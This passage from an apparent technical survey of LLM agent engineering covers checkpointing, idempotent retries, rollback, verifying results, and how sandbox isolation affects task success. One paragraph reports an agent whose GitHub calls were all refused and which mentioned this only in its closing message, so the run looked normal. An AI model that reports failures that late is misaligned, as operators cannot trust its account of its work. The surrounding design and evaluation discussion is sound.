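### Saved state, safe retries and reversible changes

If the documentation agent crashes at step seven, a program that has saved its state after each step can resume there instead of repeating the first six steps. Malik's system saves each agent's progress at key decision points for this reason. But a saved state can contain the error that caused the crash, so the program should check the last saved result before it continues.

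After a timeout, an agent often can't tell whether its request went through. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Overwriting the whole README is idempotent, but appending a section isn't, because a repeat leaves two copies. Repeating a request to open a pull request can also create duplicates. A common solution is to give each request its own identifier, so the server can recognize a repeat and return the earlier result.

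Malik's agents need this protection even when nothing crashes. Their messaging system guarantees that each message arrives at least once, so some may arrive twice. Each skill has to state whether it is safe to repeat. That statement is a declared capability like any other, and a developer should test it by running the skill twice.

A retry can go wrong in another way, by replacing a sound decision with a worse one. Shi and colleagues tested a method that prevents this:

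1. The model chooses an action, and the program checks that it is valid.
2. The model writes the action in the format the interface requires.
3. If the program can't read the result, or it describes a different action, the model gets one chance to correct the wording. The action itself stays fixed.
4. If that fails too, the ordinary retry procedure takes over.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. Token use fell in all three environments with MCP-style calls and changed little with commands. Shi and colleagues tested only this model. The method would also suit a system with approvals, because a retry can't replace the approved action with a different one.

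Some errors appear only after a step has finished, and the system then has to undo the change. Malik's system copies a device's settings before changing them and restores them if the network's health gets worse during a monitoring period. Ordinary version control or Sandlock's separate layer for file changes would let the system restore the README in the same way. Neither can undo a sent message or a published package, so steps like those belong last, after the checks.

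The checks should be run on the result rather than the agent's account of it, as Alier Forment and colleagues did by querying GitHub. A program could run the README's installation commands on a clean computer, confirm that no other file has changed and test each link. These checks don't require a second model, but a reader still has to judge whether the explanation is clear.

### Whether isolation lowers task success

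The experiments above provide little direct evidence of how isolation affects task completion, because none of them changed the isolation while keeping everything else the same. SkillsBench and the ServiceNow study, for example, ran all their agents in containers, so neither can show how many tasks failed because of the container.

Less direct evidence suggests that isolation lowers success when it removes access the task needs. In Singh and Srinivasa's test, cutting off the network halved the number of ordinary runs that finished, and letting approved requests through restored them. The failures OpenHands eliminated came from the connection between the agent and its sandbox, not from limits on what the tools could reach. An agent inside a container that holds everything its task needs might complete as many tasks as it would without isolation.

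Permission mistakes can also look like agent failures. Alier Forment and colleagues had entered one MCP credential incorrectly, so GitHub refused every call. The run looked ordinary, with a partial result and a normal cost, and the agent mentioned the problem only in its closing message. Once they fixed the credential, the same setup succeeded in all three runs. A team that tightens an agent's permissions and sees its success rate fall should check for refused requests before blaming the model or loosening the sandbox.

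### Comparisons that would settle the question

Most of the published comparisons change several things at once. A better experiment would keep the model, the agent program, the tasks and the credential the same, and vary only whether the agent gets narrow typed tools, one general tool, or a shell. The narrow tools would have to cover every task, since the ServiceNow study has already shown the effect of gaps in coverage. Researchers could repeat each version with and without a curated skill, and inside and outside a container.

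A study would need several hundred tasks, with at least ten runs of each to give a useful pass^k. Even with 729 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 80% is about 1.5 points, so 65 tasks are too few to detect small differences. The graders should count unwanted changes as failures and report the cost per completed task. If complete sets of narrow tools matched the shell on pass^k and caused fewer unwanted changes, developers would have good reason to build them. If agents with narrow tools still failed whenever a task took an unexpected turn, developers would have to set the limits in the credential and the sandbox instead.

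A test of multi-agent designs should give a single agent and a team the same token budget, since a team might otherwise do better only because it had more attempts. Researchers could also plant errors at known points, such as a wrong package name or a request that reports success without taking effect, and count how many each design catches before the README is published. They could interrupt runs to see whether saved state lets the agent finish without repeating a step that should happen only once.
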